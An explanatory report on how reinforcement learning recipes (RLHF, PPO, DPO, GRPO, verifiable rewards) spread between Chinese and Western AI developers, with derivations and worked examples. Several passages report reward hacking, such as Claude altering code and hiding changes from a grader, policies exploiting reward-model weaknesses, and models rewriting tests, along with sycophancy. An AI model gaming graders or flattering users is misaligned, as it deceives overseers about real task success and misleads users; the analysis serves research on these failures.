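# How reinforcement learning methods spread between Chinese and Western AI developers, and whether their models fail alike

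## What a reinforcement learning recipe is, and how its spread can be traced

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, apply it late in training, once a model can write fluent text. American companies and universities published some of the methods now in use, and Chinese companies published others. Models from both countries share some faults, such as cheating on automatically graded tasks and flattering the user. Whether the shared methods cause these faults is an open question.

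### Three stages of training

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word or word fragment a little better each time. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it is a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of good answers, which it learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning usually follows. People in the field call everything after pretraining "post-training".

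In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert returns to a 2016 analogy by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is the cake, supervised fine-tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning may now be too large a part of training to be the cherry, at least in the computing it uses, now that developers train models to act as agents, using tools over many steps.

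Fine-tuning needs a person or another model to write good answers, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers a model gives. Scoring takes much less work, but it also lets a model learn to cheat by getting high scores without giving good answers.

### The training loop

Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes a loop that hardly varies between developers. The developer draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes one or more answers to each. A grader scores each answer, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses the scores to make a small change to the model's weights. The changed model then answers a new batch.

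In the terms of *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the model is a policy π: for every prompt x it assigns a probability to each possible answer y. The grader is a reward function r(x, y), which returns a number between zero and some maximum. Training aims to raise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)],

the average reward over the prompts and over the answers that the policy gives to them. The oldest method of doing so, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. For each answer, it works out the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer likelier, and moves them that way in proportion to the reward:

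change in weights ∝ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Modern methods usually replace the raw reward in this formula with the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

One of Lambert's examples is the question "What is the sum of all primes < 20?", for which a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the extracted answer equals 77. Suppose the model tries eight times and gets it right three times. The average reward is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This calculation estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards from all attempts at the same question, as does GRPO, a 2024 algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO,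 a 2017 algorithm from OpenAI, instead trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

The reward goes to the complete answer. A model that reaches 77 by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that adds up the primes, and so does a model that reads 77 from a file it can open.

### The four parts of a recipe

A recipe is the published combination of choices that a developer makes after pretraining. It has four main parts, besides numerical settings such as the size of each update:

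- the optimizer, which converts scores into changes in the weights (PPO and GRPO are examples);
- the reward source, which may be a reward model, trained on human or AI comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, or a program that checks the answer against a known result or a set of tests;
- the environments and data, meaning the tasks, the tools and files that the model may use while working on them, the grader attached to each task, and any worked answers for fine-tuning;
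- the starting model, whose pretraining has already fixed much of what it can do.

Reinforcement learning that uses a checking program as the reward source is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have usually paired PPO with RLHF and GRPO with RLVR, but Wolfe points out that any optimizer can in principle work with either reward. For example, according to Lambert, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public replication of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, kept simple rule-based rewards and a base-model start but used plain PPO.

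Data can spread without an optimizer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications that followed R1's release, and many of the datasets it describes consist of problems with R1's written reasoning attached. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. Fine-tuning on such a dataset involves no reinforcement learning, but the developer still imports something from DeepSeek, perhaps more than if it had adopted GRPO and written its own problems. Starting models also spread between developers. DeepSeek built small reasoning models from Qwen2.5, a base model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba, and several of the replications also started from Qwen2.5.

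An experiment can change one part of the recipe while holding the others fixed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) applies the same revision of GRPO, with the same 300 training steps, eight answers per prompt and learning rate, to a small Qwen model and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Both train on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target, so the optimizer, reward and environment stay fixed while the starting model changes. Another run keeps the Qwen model but replaces Countdown with a shortest-path puzzle. Comparisons between commercial models lack this control. If a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model misbehave in the same way, any of the four parts might be responsible, and so might something outside the recipe.

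Some developers also change the parts of a recipe during training. *RLAnything* (2026) proposes a system that adjusts the environment, the policy and the reward model together, each in response to feedback from the others. It would be hard to tell afterwards which component of such a recipe produced a given behavior.

### Grades of evidence for adoption

Showing that a method spread from one developer to another requires evidence that the second developer used it. That evidence may be, from strongest to weakest, a technical report that lists the method as part of a particular model's training, released training code, a research paper by the developer's staff, or an inference by outsiders.

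A technical report ties a method to a model that people can download or use, though it seldom covers the whole recipe. DeepSeek named GRPO and rule-based rewards in its R1 report, but Zhang and colleagues note that the company released neither the training data nor the configurations of its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages. Someone who "adopts the R1 recipe" is therefore adopting only the part that DeepSeek published.

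Even a clear report shows only that a developer used a method, not that it copied the method from another developer. Lambert lists developers who test each problem in advance and keep those that the model solves roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time. They include Xiaomi (MiMo) and ByteDance (Seed-Thinking 1.5) in China, and Microsoft (Phi-4 Reasoning) and Ai2 (Olmo 3) in the United States. One may have copied another, but each could have arrived at the filter alone, because the arithmetic above shows that a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. When a developer cites a distinctive algorithm by name, that is much better evidence that the method spread than the use of a sensible precaution like this filter.

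Released code can be more detailed than any report, since it contains the default settings that authors forget to mention. It ranks lower because most of it consists of general libraries. Hugging Face's TRL and Ai2's Open Instruct can each run several methods, and the presence of an algorithm in a library does not reveal which model, if any, came out of it. Sometimes another document supplies the link, as when Lambert records that the library slime served for the Chinese GLM models. Code for a complete flagship model is rare. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found that only IBM had released code with which a third party could train and run its model. The index leaves out non-profits, and so it leaves out Ai2, which published the training stages, checkpoints, data and settings of Olmo 3. (Lambert, who calls this the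 most comprehensive open documentation of a reasoning model, helped to build it.)

A paper by a company's staff shows that people there know a method and have tried it, but not that the company's product depends on it. The index's scorers make this distinction in the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the score sheet from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They acknowledge that Anthropic's earlier papers on human feedback include the instructions given to the people who compared answers, but they award no point because it is unclear whether Anthropic still uses those instructions.

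Inference by outsiders is the weakest grade of evidence, but sometimes it is the only evidence available. For example, Zhang and colleagues infer that R1 wrote the reasoning in the dataset DeepSeek used for its smaller models, and they acknowledge that they had limited details.

### What the closed developers leave out

These grades matter more because companies behind commercial models seldom disclose their full training procedure, as they want to keep a competitive edge, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The index has 34 indicators for how a company builds its model, covering data, computing power, training methods and cost, and OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfy at most three. Anthropic scores three points for data acquisition, so it must score none for describing its training stages, stating their objectives or releasing code. Google and OpenAI score nothing on basic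 information about their models, such as size and architecture.

Those scores concern models from the first half of 2025, but developers still give little detail about training. In the October edition of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises the training of Claude Opus 5.5 in two sentences. The model was pretrained on large and diverse datasets, then given "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with certain values. The summary does not name an optimizer. OpenAI spreads its documentation of the GPT-5 models across system cards, launch posts and model pages. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that outside researchers therefore cannot tell whether an improvement came from post-training, better data, a larger budget or the software around the model.

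The index is only a rough guide to optimizers because it has no indicator for them. The closest indicator covers whether a company clearly describes the learning objective of each training stage. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scores 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, both below the average of 41, although anyone can download their models' weights. DeepSeek withholds a great deal, but it named its algorithm, which is more useful for tracing the spread of algorithms than a good overall score. Publishing weights also doesn't guarantee that a company will document its methods. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

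As a result, most of the documented Western adoption of Chinese methods comes from developers of open models, such as Ai2, Nvidia and the French company Mistral. Their reports do not show which methods OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use. Those three may use GRPO, a descendant of it, or something they have never described, and their lack of disclosure is poor evidence for any of these possibilities.

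This report classifies developers as Chinese or Western by where they are based, whatever the nationality of their researchers, but some institutions fit neither category. Joint papers also belong to no single side, such as the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which lists affiliations with a company called MiroMind, Fudan University in Shanghai and three universities in Singapore. Researchers also change employers, and the knowledge they take with them isn't cited, so the written record probably understates how much methods have spread.

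### Two failures, and three ways of sharing them

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the intended task. Anthropic reports that in some training exercises, Claude altered code and hid the changes from the automatic grader to get a passing mark. Wolfe and Lambert both present checkable rewards as a remedy, because a reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, and a model trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit its blind spots. A program that checks a numerical answer, such as a sum of primes, is harder to fool. But the remedy is less secure once the model can edit files, because it may be able to tamper with what the program checks.

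Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a model correctly answers that the primes below 20 add up to 77, the user objects that the total is 75, and the model apologises and accepts 75. The model hasn't tampered with a grader in that conversation, but sycophancy and grader tampering can share a cause, since a reward model that learned from people who liked being agreed with will give agreement higher scores.

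Saying that two models have "the same failure profile" can mean that they show the same kinds of failure, fail at similar rates, or fail on the same tasks. Suppose two models each attempt 100 coding tasks, and each cheats on ten of them by rewriting the tests. The models match in their kind of failure and in their exploit rate, the share of runs in which an evaluation detects reward hacking, but they may have cheated on different tasks. If each model's cheating fell at random across the 100 tasks, the expected overlap would be one task, and an overlap of eight would need an explanation.

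However, the benchmark itself might explain why two models cheat on the same tasks. If only 12 of the 100 tasks let a model edit their tests, two models that cheat on ten each would overlap on about eight by chance, even with no training in common. Matching kinds of failure are even weaker evidence of shared training, because models can only exploit the openings a benchmark gives them, and evaluators usually give both models the same benchmark. Similar cheating rates can diverge when the instructions are reworded. Anyone claiming that shared methods produce shared failures therefore has to specify whether they mean the same tasks, the same kinds of failure or similar rates, and compare that similarity with what the benchmark alone would produce.

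## 2017–2024: learning from human preferences moves from American to Chinese developers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the first method that Chinese and Western developers shared. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, published the basic method in 2017. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, and by September 2023 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baichuan had described their own versions in technical reports. The models they trained are now obsolete, but much of the mathematics carried over into GRPO.

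### Turning comparisons into a reward

People can often judge how well a task was done even when they could not write a rule for scoring it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. The researchers showed a person two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the person's choices while training the robot's policy to raise the predicted score. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours like this one.

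To get from choices to scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking contestants by their results against each other. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. A lead of one point gives it a 73 per cent chance and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players. The reward model learns by adjusting its scores so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. In other words, it minimises the average of

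−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

The formula also doesn't define what makes an answer good, so the reward model learns its raters' preferences, including any preference for flattery. The reward model is also inaccurate in places. Christiano and colleagues found that a policy could exploit these weaknesses, and that collecting fresh comparisons during training prevented this. Chinese developers later used the same remedy.

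### PPO and its clipped objective

The 2017 experiments used two older optimizers. OpenAI published PPO a month later, and it became the standard partner for a reward model.

The problem it addresses is that generating answers is expensive, so a developer would like to use each batch for several updates. With a plain policy gradient, repeated updates on the same batch often change the policy far too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tracked how far the policy had moved with a ratio ρ: the probability of an action under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the batch was generated. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or word fragment). PPO maximises the average of

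min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage, which PPO estimates with its second network (called the critic), and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The paper suggests ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective rises as its probability grows to 0.12 and is flat after that, so there is no further gain from pushing it up. With a negative advantage, the objective goes flat once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If an update has accidentally made a bad token likelier, the clip does not apply and the correction keeps its full strength.

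Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of one task. PPO was less dominant on 49 Atari games. It had the best average score over the whole of training on 30 games, but at the end of training a more complicated rival called ACER was ahead on 28 games to PPO's 19. A large part of PPO's appeal was its simplicity, since, as Schulman and colleagues point out, it takes only a few lines of changes to an ordinary policy gradient program.

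### InstructGPT

OpenAI combined these parts to train a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. About 40 hired contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on every pair within each ranking. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the dataset held between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the language model on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

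The reward in this last step had a second term:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ].

Here π_start is the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.04 the answer loses about 0.09 points of reward. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. PPO's clip compares the policy with itself a few updates ago, so many small steps can still take it far from the starting model, whereas the KL penalty always compares it with the starting model. OpenAI added the penalty to keep the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained to score.

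The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But training made the model somewhat worse at translation and reading comprehension. The authors call this an alignment tax, and they reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage.

Ouyang and colleagues state that their model learned mostly the preferences of their contractors and researchers. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English, and the contractors agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons. A Chinese company that followed the same method with its own staff would therefore train its model on a different reward.

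### Deriving DPO

In May 2023 a group at Stanford showed that a developer could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as InstructGPT, which is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_start ).

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

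The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

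If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent of the time when β = 0.1. At the lower value, the reward counts for far more than staying near the starting model.

Nobody can use this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

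r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of the policy and the starting model. The developer then trains the policy to make the recorded choices probable, exactly as one would train a reward model. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the DPO loss is

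−E log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x)/π_start(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x)/π_start(y_l | x) ] ).

At the start of training the policy equals π_start, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of the right choice is 50 per cent. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1 the predicted chance rises to about 53 per cent. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. In the paper's experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

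In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The derivation shows that the two methods share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes human choices correctly, but not that they reach the same policy from a limited set of comparisons. The loss on any one pair also keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so if annotators always judge a pair the same way, training keeps pushing the policy to widen that gap.

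### What PPO and DPO each need

PPO in the InstructGPT style keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO keeps only the policy and the frozen copy. If each network has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 56 gigabytes in PPO and 28 in DPO. Each network being trained also needs memory for its gradients, and PPO trains both the policy and the critic, while DPO trains only the policy.

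The saving depends on the size of the reward model and critic, though. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger reward models trained unstably, and they initialised the critic from it. Removing both would have cut the stored parameters by about 3 per cent. For a policy that large, DPO's greater advantages are that it avoids the slow process of generating answers during training and has fewer settings to tune. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as its benefits.

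RLHF and DPO both start from human comparisons of answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which then helps train the policy and the critic, while DPO trains the policy on them directly. A reward model can score new answers to any number of unlabelled prompts, whereas DPO learns only from existing pairs and works best when the starting model wrote the answers in them. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who use someone else's comparisons first fine-tune their model on the preferred answers, to narrow the mismatch between the model and those answers.

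This makes DPO well suited to sharing. A developer without annotators can download a file of comparisons and train on it with modest hardware.

### The first Chinese reports

Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) that it had implemented RLHF "following the approaches of" Ouyang and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues, with PPO as the optimizer. The setup has the same four networks as InstructGPT and mixes in pretraining updates for the same reason. Qwen also adopted a suggestion from Anthropic researchers to train the reward model on a broad collection of comparisons before fine-tuning it on better ones.

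The Qwen team's tests of that reward model are rare evidence of whether annotators in the two countries had the same preferences. After the broad stage of training, the model predicted 77 per cent of the choices in a set of Anthropic's comparisons and 63 per cent in a matching set from Qwen. Fine-tuning on Qwen's annotations raised the Qwen figure to 75 per cent and lowered the Anthropic figure only slightly, to 74. The two groups' preferences seem to overlap a great deal, but the prompts and answers in the two sets also differ, so the gap between the scores can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

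Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, published its report in the same month. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes a reward-model loss "consistent with that in InstructGPT", followed by PPO with four networks. The company's engineers trained the reward model only on answers from Baichuan models, because they found that answers from other companies' models did not improve its accuracy. They began safety training with DPO, a method published about four months before the report, using a small amount of labelled data to fix specific weaknesses, and then moved on to PPO.

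Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in March 2024 with *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which cites the same American papers and adds several new ideas. InternLM2 uses a single reward model with a different instruction for each kind of task, whereas Meta had trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2. The laboratory trained this model on up to 2.4 million comparisons, at least twice as many as InstructGPT's.

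The laboratory's account of reward hacking is the most detailed in these early Chinese reports. As PPO training went on, the policy moved towards answers that the reward model overrated. After each round, the researchers looked for the trick the policy had learned, paired answers from early and late in the round to expose it, and added these comparisons to the reward model's training data. They report that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop a given trick. Meanwhile, human annotators labelled a wider range of answers for a slower, general improvement. The laboratory ran three rounds of this process, which extends the 2017 remedy and shows that a Chinese developer had met the problem OpenAI's KL penalty was meant to contain. Any policy trained hard against an imperfect reward model can run into this problem, so the shared method is enough to explain the early resemblance.

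InternLM2's settings also suggest some copying between Chinese developers. Its policy and critic have the same learning rates as Qwen's. Both teams trained the critic alone for the first 50 steps and sampled answers with the same cut-off, which excludes the least likely tokens. "InternLM2 Technical Report" gives no source for these values, and other settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty, differ from Qwen's. The four matching values may have been borrowed, or they may be what most engineers used at the time.

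Alibaba moved from PPO to DPO in the summer of 2024. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba first trained Qwen2 with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. In a second, online stage, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. Alibaba had dropped PPO and its critic but still used a reward model and sampling, which DPO was designed to avoid. The online stage gave the policy feedback on its own latest answers, which a fixed dataset cannot provide.

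| Report | Published | Method | KL coefficient β | Steps training the critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen Technical Report* | September 2023 | PPO | 0.04 | 50 |
| *Baichuan 2* | September 2023 | PPO, with DPO first for safety | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 20 |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | March 2024 | PPO | 0.01 | 50 |
| *Qwen2 Technical Report* | July 2024 | DPO, offline and then online | not given | no critic |

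These four reports are the strongest grade of evidence for adoption. They also show that the developers mainly adopted the optimizer and the form of the reward model. The Qwen, Baichuan and InternLM2 teams all relied on their own annotators for at least part of their data.

Qwen2 added one component from Alibaba's own research. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) proposes a replacement for AdamW, the standard routine for turning gradients into weight changes, to reduce the alignment tax that OpenAI had described. The paper tests it on an earlier Qwen model with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. With KTO, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, rose from 7.18 to as much as 7.46. The comparisons in that experiment came from UltraFeedback, another Chinese project.

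### Data and reward models from China

In 2023 companies such as OpenAI had large private collections of human comparisons of model answers, but researchers working on open models had very few. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap without human annotators. Most of them worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing or at other Chinese institutions, and one was also at the University of Illinois. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it all four answers to a prompt together to keep its scoring consistent, and required it to give reasons for its scores. This produced about 340,000 comparisons, while Anthropic's public set of helpfulness comparisons had 118,000.

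Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgement against people's by training a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and testing it on four sets of human comparisons. The model agreed with the human choice 67 per cent of the time on average, well ahead of the open reward models available then. OpenAI's contractors, judging different material, agreed with one another on 73 per cent of comparisons, which gives a rough idea of the highest score to expect.

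GPT-4 supplied the scores in those comparisons, however, so the preferences were not Chinese. Any model trained on them indirectly learned OpenAI's preferences, including the Qwen model in the experiment by Alibaba's researchers. If UltraFeedback is why models from the two countries resemble each other, the resemblance comes from an American model.

Skywork, a Chinese company, built a reward model on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a later study of how similar different language models' outputs are, uses it alongside reward models from Nvidia and Ai2. *R3* (2025) compares it with other reward models on tasks of varying difficulty. Skywork's model scored 67.3 overall, two InternLM2 models scored 67.1 and 68.3, and a much larger model from Nvidia scored 69.5. By this measure, Chinese and American developers were making reward models of about the same quality.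 But neither study shows that a Western company trained a product on Skywork's scores.

The benchmarks for reward models were largely American. Ai2's RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, was the usual choice in China as well as the United States. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that one of Nvidia's reward models scored higher than its own on RewardBench. The team also found in repeated experiments that reward models with higher scores on such benchmarks did not reliably produce better models when used in reinforcement learning.

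## 2024 to January 2025: GRPO, verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

Alibaba had dropped PPO by mid-2024 but still relied on a reward model. Developers can often do without one in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that rewards from such checks turned a base model into a strong reasoner without any fine-tuning on worked answers. DeepSeek had developed the optimizer, GRPO, itself. But OpenAI had been training graders for mathematics since 2021, and Ai2 had named the approach of rewarding answers that pass such checks two months before R1 came out.

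### Graders for mathematics before GRPO

In 2021 OpenAI researchers published GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, along with a "verifier", a language model that estimated whether a finished solution was correct. To train it, they had another model write many solutions and labelled each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known answer. For each new problem, the other model wrote a batch of solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest.

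An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, so it doesn't show where a solution went wrong. A process reward model scores each step. In 2023 OpenAI had people mark the individual steps of solutions, trained a process reward model on their labels, and released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Human labelling of this kind is slow and not very accurate. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, citing a discussion on the dataset's code page.

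Math-Shepherd, a Chinese project from the end of 2023, labeled the steps of math solutions without human annotators. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed from the second step and none succeed from the third, the third step probably contains the error. Math-Shepherd used a grader trained on these labels with PPO, an American algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

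Math-Shepherd's influence on *DeepSeekMath* is about as clear as any in the published record. Peiyi Wang, Math-Shepherd's first author, worked on *DeepSeekMath* as an intern at DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek team used Math-Shepherd's method to build the training data for its own reward model.

### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in February 2024 as a variant of PPO that needs less memory and compute. PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because it must predict the final reward from every point in an answer, although the reward model usually scores only the end. GRPO removes the critic and compares each answer's reward with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

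For a question q, the policy writes a group of G answers and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. GRPO then maximises

min( ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ) − β·D,

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The ratio ρ and the clip are the same as in PPO. D is the drift penalty, which for each token equals

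D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1.

Here π is the token's probability under the policy and π_ref is its probability under a reference model, usually the model that reinforcement learning started from. When the two are equal, D is zero. If the policy has doubled the token's probability, D is 0.19, and if it has halved it, D is 0.31. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, which makes the penalties about 0.008 and 0.012.

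InstructGPT's penalty used only the logarithm, which is negative wherever the policy gives text a lower probability than the reference model does. The extra part of D, π_ref/π − 1, averages zero over the policy's own output, because weighting π_ref/π by π and summing gives the total of the reference model's probabilities, which is one. So D has the same average as InstructGPT's logarithm, the KL divergence, but is never negative. GRPO subtracts the penalty from the objective, which keeps it out of the advantages, whereas InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward.

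Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update moves probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. As with a plain average, if the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and only the drift penalty affects the update.

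Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only +0.38, and the single wrong answer gets −2.65. A rare success may be the first sound solution to a hard problem, a lucky guess or a trick that fooled the grader, and all three get the same advantage. So when a model happens on a trick for a question it can't otherwise solve, that answer gets the largest advantage GRPO can give. PPO would reinforce the trick too, because its critic would have predicted a low reward.

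Averaging over tokens also means that long wrong answers are penalized less per token. In the example above, each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and a tenth of that in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Later revisions of GRPO changed both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation.

Without the critic, GRPO keeps three networks in memory: the policy, the reference model and the reward model. If a program grades the answers, only the policy and the reference model are left, as in DPO. However, the policy has to generate many answers to each question.

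### What DeepSeekMath tested

The model in *DeepSeekMath* had 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it was further pretrained on mathematical web pages and fine-tuned on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning used about 144,000 English questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and the model generated 64 answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH, a Chinese school mathematics test, although none of the reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese.

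Shao and colleagues updated the policy only once for each batch of answers. The policy being updated was still the one that had generated the answers, so ρ equaled 1 and the clip had no effect. This made GRPO, in its first published run, closer to REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline than to PPO.

A program judged which solutions were right, a reward model learned from those judgements, and GRPO used the reward model's scores to train the policy. On a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared this setup with a simpler method that fine-tunes the policy on its own answers that a rule marks correct. GRPO did better, but the simpler method also differs in never penalising wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show that a reward model beats a rule.

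DeepSeekMath also reports a version of GRPO with a process reward model, which scores every step. GRPO normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This version did better than the one with a single reward at the end. A year later, DeepSeek trained R1 without a process reward model.

Shao and colleagues also had the model answer each question K times, before and after reinforcement learning, and measured how often the majority answer was right and how often at least one answer was right. Training raised the first rate but not the second. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it hadn't learned to solve new ones. They suspected that their narrow set of questions and simple sampling were partly to blame. If the finding holds more widely, much of what a trained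 model does, including its bad habits, was already present in the starting model, and reinforcement learning affects how often it appears.

### o1 and the name RLVR

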